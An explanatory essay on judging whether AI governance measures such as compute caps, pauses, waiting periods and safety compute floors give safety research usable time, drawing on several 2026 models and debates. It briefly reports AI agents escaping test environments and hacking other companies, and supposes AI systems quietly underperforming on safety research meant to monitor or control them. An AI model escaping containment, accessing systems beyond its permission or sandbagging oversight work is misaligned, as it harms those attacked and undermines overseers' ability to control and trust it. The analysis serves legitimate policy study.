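# How to judge whether an AI governance measure gives safety research more time or only signals action

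## What it means for a measure to give safety research more time

Governments and AI companies have proposed or adopted many partial measures for advanced AI, such as disclosure laws, audits, reviews before release, limits on computing power and short pauses. Supporters often argue that such measures give safety research more time, so that researchers will know more about keeping AI systems safe when dangerous capabilities arrive. The length of a restriction is a poor guide to how much time it gives them. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data) by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails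 in new essay*. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and argues for a much longer slowdown. He thinks his group's model underestimates the delay a little. But even if the true delay is five times the model's estimate, the six-week postponement produced a delay of only about two weeks, mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

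### What AI progress is made from

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists several inputs that a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, uses at once. These are training compute, experiment compute, and human and AI labour. Compute is computing power, which developers count in chip-hours or in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Training compute is used for the runs that produce a model. Experiment compute is used for the many smaller runs that test a new method or mix of data before researchers use it in a large run. Researchers and engineers provide the human labour. The models themselves provide the AI labour by writing code, running experiments and generating training data, which also requires compute. All this work produces better algorithms, so the next model can reach a given level of capability with fewer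 operations.

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity called effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by how much more each operation accomplishes than it would have with older methods. Algorithms keep improving while a run is delayed, which is a large part of why a late run loses less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months. A run that starts six weeks late on the same chips can then use methods that are about 17 per cent more efficient, so the developer gets its model later but also gets a stronger one. In the meantime, the developer can use the chips for experiments or for further training of existing models.

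Cutting research effort slows algorithmic progress, but less than proportionally. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, which estimate software progress from experiment compute and automation. Both use a semi-endogenous growth model from economics. In its common form, the growth rate of efficiency *A* is proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *R* is research effort, λ (usually below 1) accounts for duplicated work when more researchers work at once, and β accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. With λ at 0.5, halving research effort cuts the rate of progress by about 29 per cent.

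Halving one input need not halve *R* either. A shortage of human researchers slows research only a little if AI agents can take over their work. But if every promising idea needs a big experiment before anyone can trust it, a limit on experiment compute slows all of the research, however many agents the developer runs. The estimates depend heavily on which of these is closer to the truth, and forecasters disagree about that.

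Larsen and Dean conclude that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces one of the listed inputs or imposes a safeguard that makes the developer use them less efficiently. Their example of such a safeguard is giving up "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text.

### Net delay and usable time

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, ties the idea to dates: to pace is to delay the time at which AI of a given capability level exists. The net delay from a measure is therefore a difference between two dates:

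net delay = arrival of the capability with the measure − arrival without it

The date with the measure in force already reflects developers' catching up and workarounds, which is why a six-week postponement can yield a net delay of only days. The date without the measure has to be estimated, because once a rule is in force nobody can observe what developers would have done otherwise.

The result also depends on which capability one asks about. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones that recur in most of the published estimates:

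- An Automated Coder (AC) fully automates software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasters describe it as the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their own median dates for it range from 2027 to 2030.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) works at the level of the best human AI researchers and so automates AI research entirely.
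- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

Takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up AI research, runs from the first of these milestones to the last. In one worked example, the forecasters assume that it lasts 18 months if nobody slows down. A measure can shift some milestones more than others. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for capability research (work that makes AI models more capable). Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it applied throughout takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait again. These are medians of wide distributions, from a model that nobody can yet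 check against a real takeoff. The estimate's implication that a recurring two-week wait does more than a single six-week postponement is more believable than its exact numbers.

Usable time is the part of the net delay in which safety research can make progress that it would not otherwise have made. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in Axios' *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring. Whether anyone can solve them in that time depends on when the delay comes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology on bacteria. He thinks models in 2026 can teach researchers a great deal.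 Even if one disputes his dates, a year's delay does little for safety research if researchers have nothing relevant to study, or if the same rule takes away the compute and models they need.

A measure can also help safety research without giving it more time. For example, a developer that doubles the compute of its safety teams gets more safety work done per month, but the number of months stays the same.

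### The families of partial measures

About ten kinds of measure come up in the debate, and a single law can combine several. Disclosure rules require a developer to report on its models or its work, including test results, incidents or how it uses its compute. In Larsen and Dean's sample report, a company devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capability research and 4 per cent to research that does not advance capabilities. In an audit, outsiders check whether such reports are true and whether the company follows its own rules.

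In a release review, a government body or licensed tester examines a finished model before its public release and may have the power to hold it back. With a safety case, the developer must present a structured, evidence-based argument that it can train or use a given model safely.

Other measures act on the research itself. A compute cap limits the share or amount of a developer's compute that may go to capability research. A safety compute floor sets a minimum share for safety research; the AI Futures Project suggests starting at around 5 per cent and rising to about 25 per cent once the arrangement works. A waiting period bars developers from using a new model to build better ones for some time after training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a deployment lag and defines it as a rule that developers do AI research only with models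 at least a given number of months old. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), SB 27, a bill introduced in California's legislature in December 2026, contains both a cap and a lag.

A temporary pause stops the improvement of frontier models altogether. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce one by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies can also pause on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its model training.

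Export controls and liability are less direct. Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and similar goods to certain countries, so they slow only foreign developers. Liability makes a developer pay for harm its models cause but lets it choose its own precautions, which may or may not include slowing down.

Most of these measures have purposes besides delay. Liability compensates victims. A release review can catch a model that would help someone build a weapon, even if it doesn't delay the next model. The AI Futures Project lists protection against misuse and time to soften job losses among the reasons for pacing. It wants companies to try out some measures early mainly so that regulators and auditors learn how to run them. A measure that adds no time for safety research may still be well worth having, but it is a mistake to plan as if it had added time.

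### Two ways for a measure to end up symbolic

Sociologists noticed decades ago that organisations can adopt rules that have little effect. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them, then shield their everyday work from those structures, which they called decoupling. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, perhaps at great expense, but the activity has little connection with the goal.

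A safety compute floor is open to policy–practice decoupling, because a developer could accept the floor and relabel some of its capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It therefore proposes making developers publish the work they do on the reserved compute, so that any capability research done there would also benefit their competitors.

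Release review is more prone to means–ends decoupling. A developer could submit every model for review before selling it, and answer every question honestly, while its staff use the unreleased model to build the next one. The review would make the public safer from a bad release, but the next capability would arrive on the same day as before. Audits can fail in a similar way. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with banking supervisors, arguing that banking supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator without such backing might inspect everything and still have no effect on what developers do.

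Bromley and Powell thought that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common as monitoring spread, because an organisation under inspection cannot easily ignore a rule. This is a concern for AI governance, where much effort goes into better auditing. An auditor can establish that a developer obeyed a compute cap, but if the cap was higher than the share the developer already meant to use, obeying it required no change and caused no delay. A binding measure forces a developer to act differently than it otherwise would have.

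Voluntary promises raise the same doubt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic was "safety-washing", since it might have just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later training stages anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capability work to safety. Anthropic could fully keep its promise whether the pause was safety-washing or a real shift toward safety.

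### How the question arose

For a long time, few people in AI safety wanted to discuss slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues dismissed the idea as hopeless or extreme, although societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as nuclear energy and human cloning, out of concern for safety or ethics. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include moving researchers and money from riskier projects to safer ones and halting particular kinds of work until someone could show they were safe.

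In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model, for six months or longer. No leading developer adopted the pause.

More than three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in late July, warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the time of Nolan's report *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic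 endorsed the text, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses how different this is from a pause, whose advocates want development to stop now.

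Amodei went further in September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer, and that the OpenAI break-out had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater capabilities. His plan started with placing outside evaluators inside each company, and Anthropic committed to admit them. Coordination among democratic countries would come next, followed by worldwide coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing itself.

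By then "pacing" was a popular term without a settled meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew how pacing would work, so opponents could attack proposals nobody had made and supporters could promise benefits that would not come. Even people who want more time for safety research disagree about how much is needed. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it to advance alignment. He considers an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

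## Decide which added time safety research can use

Amodei's extra year or two and Lifland's many years are both amounts of calendar time, but what safety researchers can do with a year depends on when it comes, because the models they study, the tools they use and the evidence they have all change as AI improves. A developer or a country usually has to choose between slowing down early and slowing down late, because it can delay only for as long as its lead over rivals allows. A month of delay used now may not be available later.

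### Why late months may be worth more

When AI models are close to becoming dangerous, researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones and use them as research assistants. They can also show sceptics concrete evidence, and governments pay more attention to a problem they can see. A developer that isn't rushed is also more likely to accept a burdensome safeguard on the model that needs it.

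felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls this period a "critical window": a range of capabilities, just short of the seriously dangerous ones, in which preparation does the most good. For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, researchers in the window could build good "model organisms". These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it.

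On this view, a short early pause may add no useful time. Suppose the window opens two years from now and developers normally take six months to cross it. A six-month pause today delays the window, but developers still cross it in six months. Halving the speed of progress inside the window would give researchers a year there instead. An early pause can even reduce the useful time, because chips and algorithms improve during it and progress may be unusually fast afterwards (the overhang). If that burst falls inside the window, researchers get less time there than they would with no pause. felipecalerof makes this criticism of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

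More time in the window is not always better, though. Researchers eventually run out of useful things to do with models of a given strength, while thieves get more time to steal the models and other developers get more time to copy them. felipecalerof therefore wants restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen, so that capabilities can rise a little when research stalls and then slow again.

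### Why early months may be worth more

The weakness of waiting for the window is that nobody will know exactly when it opens. felipecalerof concedes that people may be unsure even when they are inside it. If takeoff lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, a government that spends the first year confirming the danger and passing a law has only six months left to slow down.

Some preparation also takes a long time however good the models are. In serial research, each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so adding people or chips does little to speed it up. A regulator has to hire inspectors and learn to judge safety cases. Security work has to come early too, because a long stay in the critical window gives thieves more opportunities.

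In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is not writing on its behalf, argues that societies should start "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow AI down before they know whether they will need it. He doubts that a single pause is the right picture and prefers a system in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new stage of development. Under such a system, time goes first into setting up the evaluators and the rules, then into meeting the standards.

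Carlsmith gives a rough way to tell when more delay stops being worthwhile. While the world waits for safe superintelligence, people still die of other causes and other catastrophes can happen. He puts an individual's average risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve in the first few years of delay, when researchers can do the easiest valuable work, but perhaps not if the delay lasts decades. He also notes that the other risks may grow as AI makes biological weapons easier to build, which is a reason to take any pause sooner.

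The AI Futures Project leans towards starting a slowdown early, which fits Lifland's view that it must last many years. Someone who expects to need ten years gains little by waiting for the best six months to slow down.

### The timing question in numbers

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the choice for one developer, which divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers only takeoff, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI:

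hazard = [*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both rise with capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. In this model, delay without learning usually increases the total danger, because it adds months of running dangerous models and leaves the number of steps unchanged.

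The value of a short pause, per month, is the hazard it removes minus the hazard it adds:

value = *m* × *A* − *w*

In this formula, *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model for that month.

Gan takes the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, which judges that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and that requiring safety cases would cut that probability to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Almost every result in the paper depends on this figure, which nobody has measured. The paper therefore shows what follows if the forecasters are roughly right about safety research, but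 gives no independent reason to believe that they are.

With these inputs, a month's pause at the start of takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The reduction shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from just before month 16 a pause adds hazard, because the current model is dangerous by then and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. At full speed, three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

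In Gan's analysis, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, starting immediately is still best. If half of what researchers learn on early models stops being useful on the final ones, the best start is month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. A substantial wait helps only if both are true, in which case the best start is month 9 and the remaining risk is 27 per cent instead of 30. If takeoff also lasts 36 months, the best start is month 26 and waiting lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points.

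In this model, starting somewhat too early is a fairly minor mistake, while starting in the last two months of an 18-month takeoff can raise the risk. Month zero is the arrival of the Automated Coder, so the result supports acting promptly once takeoff begins. It doesn't support a short pause years earlier, and it is consistent with the idea of a critical window that opens around the start of takeoff.

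### The same delay can do very different amounts of good

Gan also compares six rules. Five delay some milestone by up to a year, and the sixth, a safety compute floor that takes compute only from customers, delays nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A minus sign means the rule raises the probability.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Half of knowledge carries over to the final models | A fifth of safety compute advances capability |
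|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 58.6 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 48.7 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | −1.9 | −23.9 |
| Waiting period for new models | 6.8 | −12.1 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Safety floor paid for by customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 27.7 |

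On these numbers, a pause that allows safety research lowers the risk more than four times as much as an equally long pause that sends all compute to customers. The AI Futures Project suggested the customer-only version, which should be easier to check. The waiting period does poorly because it slows research most near the end of takeoff, when each extra month means running a very dangerous model. A rule can therefore add a lot of net delay but little time that safety research can use.

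When safety research is weak, the ceiling can increase the total danger, because a developer under it has to slow down a great deal and a lower monthly hazard can add up to more over many more months. Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk also depends on a modelling choice. In every column of the table, Gan rescales the dangers so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent. If the dangers are held fixed instead, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 per cent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 per cent.

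How the developer complies matters at least as much. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a hazard ceiling of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months of takeoff plus permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario supposes, no rule can guarantee both limits.

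Gan does find a way to keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so repeating the schedule takes only 12.5 per cent of it, and the rest can go to safety. The risk falls to 8 per cent, but customers get no service for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder version with seven and a half months of learning also leaves an 8 per cent risk. Customers then lose about half of the first two years' services, but only 4 per cent over five years. The paper leaves the question open for productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

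If safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the waiting period raises it by 16.8. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. That benefit depends on the assumption that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous. People who worry about an overhang dispute this assumption.

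### Whether a pause deprives researchers of the models they need

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) objected to a pause because alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a real model, see where it fails and change it. During a pause, they would have to work with models weaker than the ones they worry about, so they would learn more slowly and might perfect methods that fail later.

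This is a serious objection to a long pause at a low level of capability, and it resembles Amodei's reason for thinking that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The objection is weaker once the available models can deceive, plan and act over long periods. Researchers are also far from understanding the models they have, so they would still have work to do when a pause began.

Gan's case in which half of early knowledge is wasted gives a rough estimate of how much Belrose's worry matters. In that case, an immediate year-long pause leaves a risk of about 30 per cent instead of 15. That is a large loss, but the pause is still much better than full speed. The loss would be greater if almost no early knowledge carried over, and nobody knows how much does.

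Stronger models may also help less than the objection implies. If researchers cannot tell a good solution from a persuasive bad one, they cannot safely leave the problem to an AI, however capable it is. On such problems, time spent building human expertise on weaker models may make later AI help usable.

Belrose's point counts most against rules that stop all AI development. The staged system Carlsmith prefers lets researchers move to a stronger model once they have made the current one safe enough. felipecalerof's adjustable brakes would also allow this.

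### Who would do the work

How much delay safety research needs depends on who will do the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem without a very long time. He puts most of his hope in automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work. A rule meant to help that plan must let researchers use models capable enough for the task and leave enough compute to run them. If every chip goes to customers during a pause, researchers won't have that compute.

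Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that today's human researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment, so they would instead use a pause to raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects any version that works on biological brains to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers would avoid part of that wait, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A one-year delay could matter a great deal to a plan based on AI labour but hardly at all to one based on enhanced humans.

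Academics and nonprofits can study a frontier model only if its developer lets them. If a rule delays a model's release by six months for review, the developer's safety staff can work on the model during that time, but outside researchers have only older models unless the rule also gives them access to the new one.

### Reserving compute for safety research

A safety compute floor is the most direct way to give safety researchers the chips they need. The AI Futures Project would pilot one at 5 to 20 per cent of a developer's compute before raising it to 25. In its example of the later arrangement, another 70 per cent must serve customers, so at most 5 per cent remains for capability research. Most of the delay would come from that limit on capability research rather than from the safety floor itself.

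*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The share of its total compute was smaller, because the total also includes the chips that serve customers. The paper also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. A floor near the bottom of the pilot range might therefore require little change from a developer, while a floor of 25 per cent would be a large change.

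Extra compute for safety research has diminishing returns. Gan assumes in both papers that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Under this formula, raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent speeds up learning by about 62 per cent. Over an 18-month takeoff, this adds as much knowledge as 11 more months at the old rate would, although much of it arrives too late to protect the earlier models. The calculation gives a sense of how compute and time can substitute for each other.

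The AI Futures Project hopes that requiring publication will keep capability research off the reserved chips, but publication could also shorten the delay that the rest of the arrangement creates. Some genuine safety research makes models more capable, and publishing it would let every developer use the improvement, including those outside the rule. Carlsmith notes that sharing safety work can also reveal commercial secrets, though he considers this more manageable than sharing everything an evaluator needs to approve a new model.

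### Who should give up the compute

The compute for a floor can come from customers or from capability research, and only taking it from capability research creates delay. Gan compares the two using the same model of takeoff. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but may not reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay any capability by more than 12 months. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during takeoff.

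For each percentage point of total compute that moves from capability research to safety, takeoff ends about 0.11 months later, or roughly three days. The delay gives researchers longer to learn, so the move cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than taking the same compute from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would release at the end of takeoff. If customers could use all of that compute at once, waiting would lose them a lot, and taking compute from them during takeoff would achieve the same reduction in risk with less loss. If they could use none of it, they would lose less from slowing capability research. The better option changes when customers can use about 63.5 per cent of all compute after takeoff.

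When the compute for safety research comes from customers, timing again affects the risk. A constant safety share of 14.8 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Starting with more than a third of compute on safety and reducing the share as takeoff proceeds lowers it to 51 per cent, for the same total loss of service. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, this declining share lowers it to 14 per cent. Every capability still arrives on its original date, so the net delay is zero. Letting the regulator cut capability research too lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point at this budget.

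Several plausible changes in assumptions would reverse the advice about whether customers or capability research should give up compute. Capability research should give it up, regardless of what customers could use later, if it normally takes more than 64 per cent of the total, if its speed depends only weakly on compute, or if about nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent, but Gan reads it as a reason to slow capability research. Allowing a larger loss of service also favours taking compute from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

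If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from customers reduces the hazard more than slowing capability research does. The advice to spend heavily at the start could also be wrong if safety research became more than about three times as productive during takeoff.

Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule comes within 0.28 points of the best rule from the same set of options. Where safety work does advance capability, the regulator can fall 5.9 points short of the best result in the main case. A regulator setting a floor may therefore benefit more from knowing how much safety work advances capability than from measuring its productivity exactly. Published research would provide some evidence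 about this effect.

### When AI systems do the safety research

AI systems may do worse work on safety than on other tasks, though plans that rely on automated alignment research assume they will do equally well. Carlsmith stresses that AI systems doing such research must be safe. An unsafe model could hold back on research meant to detect or control models like it. Even a well-meaning model might do poor work on a task it had ethical doubts about, such as teaching another model to evade monitors.

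Neither failure would be easy to see. Research often produces negative results, so a supervisor could mistake withheld effort for a hard problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that this made safety research a third less productive than Gan assumes. Its productivity would then be about 0.67 of the assumed value. This falls in the range from 0.57 to 0.69, where the paper does not establish whether a regulator could keep both a ceiling and a deadline. A safety compute floor would not reveal the loss, because a developer could run the required number of chips on safety research and pass an audit while getting much less research than it paid for.

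This possibility also weakens one reason for preferring late time. Much of the research that strong models are supposed to make possible involves building systems that deceive or escape control, so that people can learn to detect them. These tasks are the most likely to trouble a model with ethical doubts. Developers would need to test for this problem before planners count AI labour towards usable time. For example, they could give each new model matched tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capability research.

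## Check whether the measure limits anything AI development depends on

Larsen and Dean's condition for a slowdown is that developers have fewer inputs or that a safeguard makes them get less out of their inputs. An evaluator can test any measure against this condition by asking which input would shrink and what a developer's staff would have to stop doing on the day the rule took effect. If the measure's supporters can't answer, it probably doesn't directly add time for safety research.

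It is almost true by definition that a company with the same chips, people and models, used equally well, will make the same progress. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a developer may be able to spare or replace the input it loses. In Larsen and Dean's sample report, 7 per cent of the company's compute is idle, so a small cut might remove only unused machines.

Safeguards can also slow AI development. The AI Futures Project describes several that use compute or slow a company down, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, restricting the information that flows between AI agents inside the company, and running other models to monitor those agents. It also imagines companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If efficiency normally improves sixfold a year, this would undo about 15 months of efficiency gains. Requiring a safeguard doesn't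 slow a developer further if it would have adopted that safeguard anyway.

### Slower routes through money, law and politics

Larsen and Dean's list leaves out money, which buys all the other inputs. A measure that lowers a developer's revenue or deters investors can leave it with fewer chips and researchers in two years, even if it affects neither today. This is consistent with the test, since an input eventually shrinks, but it has to shrink early enough to matter. A fall in investment that reduces chip purchases in 2029 does not delay a takeoff that begins in 2027.

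Revenue can also weaken a measure. Larsen and Dean would move compute from capability research to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 per cent in their example. The AI Futures Project counts the continuing revenue as an advantage because it makes the rule cheaper for companies to accept. But companies can spend some of that revenue on more chips, and a cap set as a share of total compute lets capability research grow with the total. Suppose a cap cuts capability research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's compute while the total doubles every year. After about two years, the company is using as much compute for capability research as it did before the cap. The cap still slows the research, because the company would otherwise be using more than four times as much, but a cap set as a fixed amount would slow it more.

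Liability gives a company reason to delay if it expects to save more in damages than it loses in profit. Suppose waiting another month would cost a developer $1 billion in profit and cut the chance of a $20 billion court award from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Waiting would save $400 million on average, so the developer goes ahead. A larger award could change the decision, but the company can't pay more than it has. Liability therefore deters moderate harms better than catastrophes, which are the main reason for wanting more time. It can still cause delay indirectly if insurers or investors insist on safeguards that slow research.

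Disclosure may lead to later restrictions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, as an attempt to generate evidence for future policy. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

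In November 2026 California went further and published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments. Those incidents might have led to the same recommendations without SB 53, the state's disclosure law, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. A planner could estimate the probability that a disclosure law leads to a stricter rule. If it raises the chance of a later one-year delay by 5 percentage points, it adds about 18 days of delay on average, though it adds none if the later rule never passes.

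A rule can also reduce the inputs of companies it does not cover. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy.

### What each kind of measure takes away

The table applies the test to seven kinds of measure. Real laws often combine several of them, and the measures can do more together than separately.

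| Measure | Input it limits | What the developer must stop doing | When it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, apart from some staff time | Keeping the reported facts secret | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Audit | None of its own | Breaking the rule that the auditor checks | The rule asks for nothing new |
| Release review | Revenue and customer data, after a lag | Selling a new model before approval | Staff use the model internally and investors cover the lost sales |
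| Liability | Money, and efficiency if the developer adds safeguards | Nothing in particular | Expected damages are small beside the profit from moving fast |
| Compute cap | Compute for training, experiments and AI labour | Capability research above the cap | The cap is higher than the share the developer planned to use |
| Waiting period | AI labour | Using its newest models for capability research | Older models do the work about as well, or the developer would have waited anyway |
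| Ban on capability research | Training compute, experiment compute and AI labour | Training and experiments that improve its models | The developer had planned no such work for that period |

Disclosure and audits fail this test on their own, but most measures that pass it require them. Larsen and Dean argue that without them, a company could ignore a restriction on some of its chips and misreport what those chips were doing. An audit may therefore make companies comply with a compute cap they would have ignored, in which case part of the resulting delay is due to the audit.

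How much a compute cap restricts depends on what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer: experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training, and the use of AI models inside the company for any of these. Under a narrower definition, a developer could meet the cap by relabelling its work. Compute that serves customers can also help research. In the sample report, 2 per cent of all compute goes to customer conversations that the company later uses for training. The AI Futures Project would therefore extend such a rule to data by having companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data that outside AI systems generate.

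A waiting period limits the quality of AI labour but not its quantity, since a developer may run as many agents as it likes once they are old enough. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum age of nine months and expects the rule to slow companies more when takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. If models improve slowly, or do little of the research, the rule barely slows them. According to Lifland and colleagues, the wait under the California bill SB 27 runs from the last change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a company restarts the wait each time it retrains the model.

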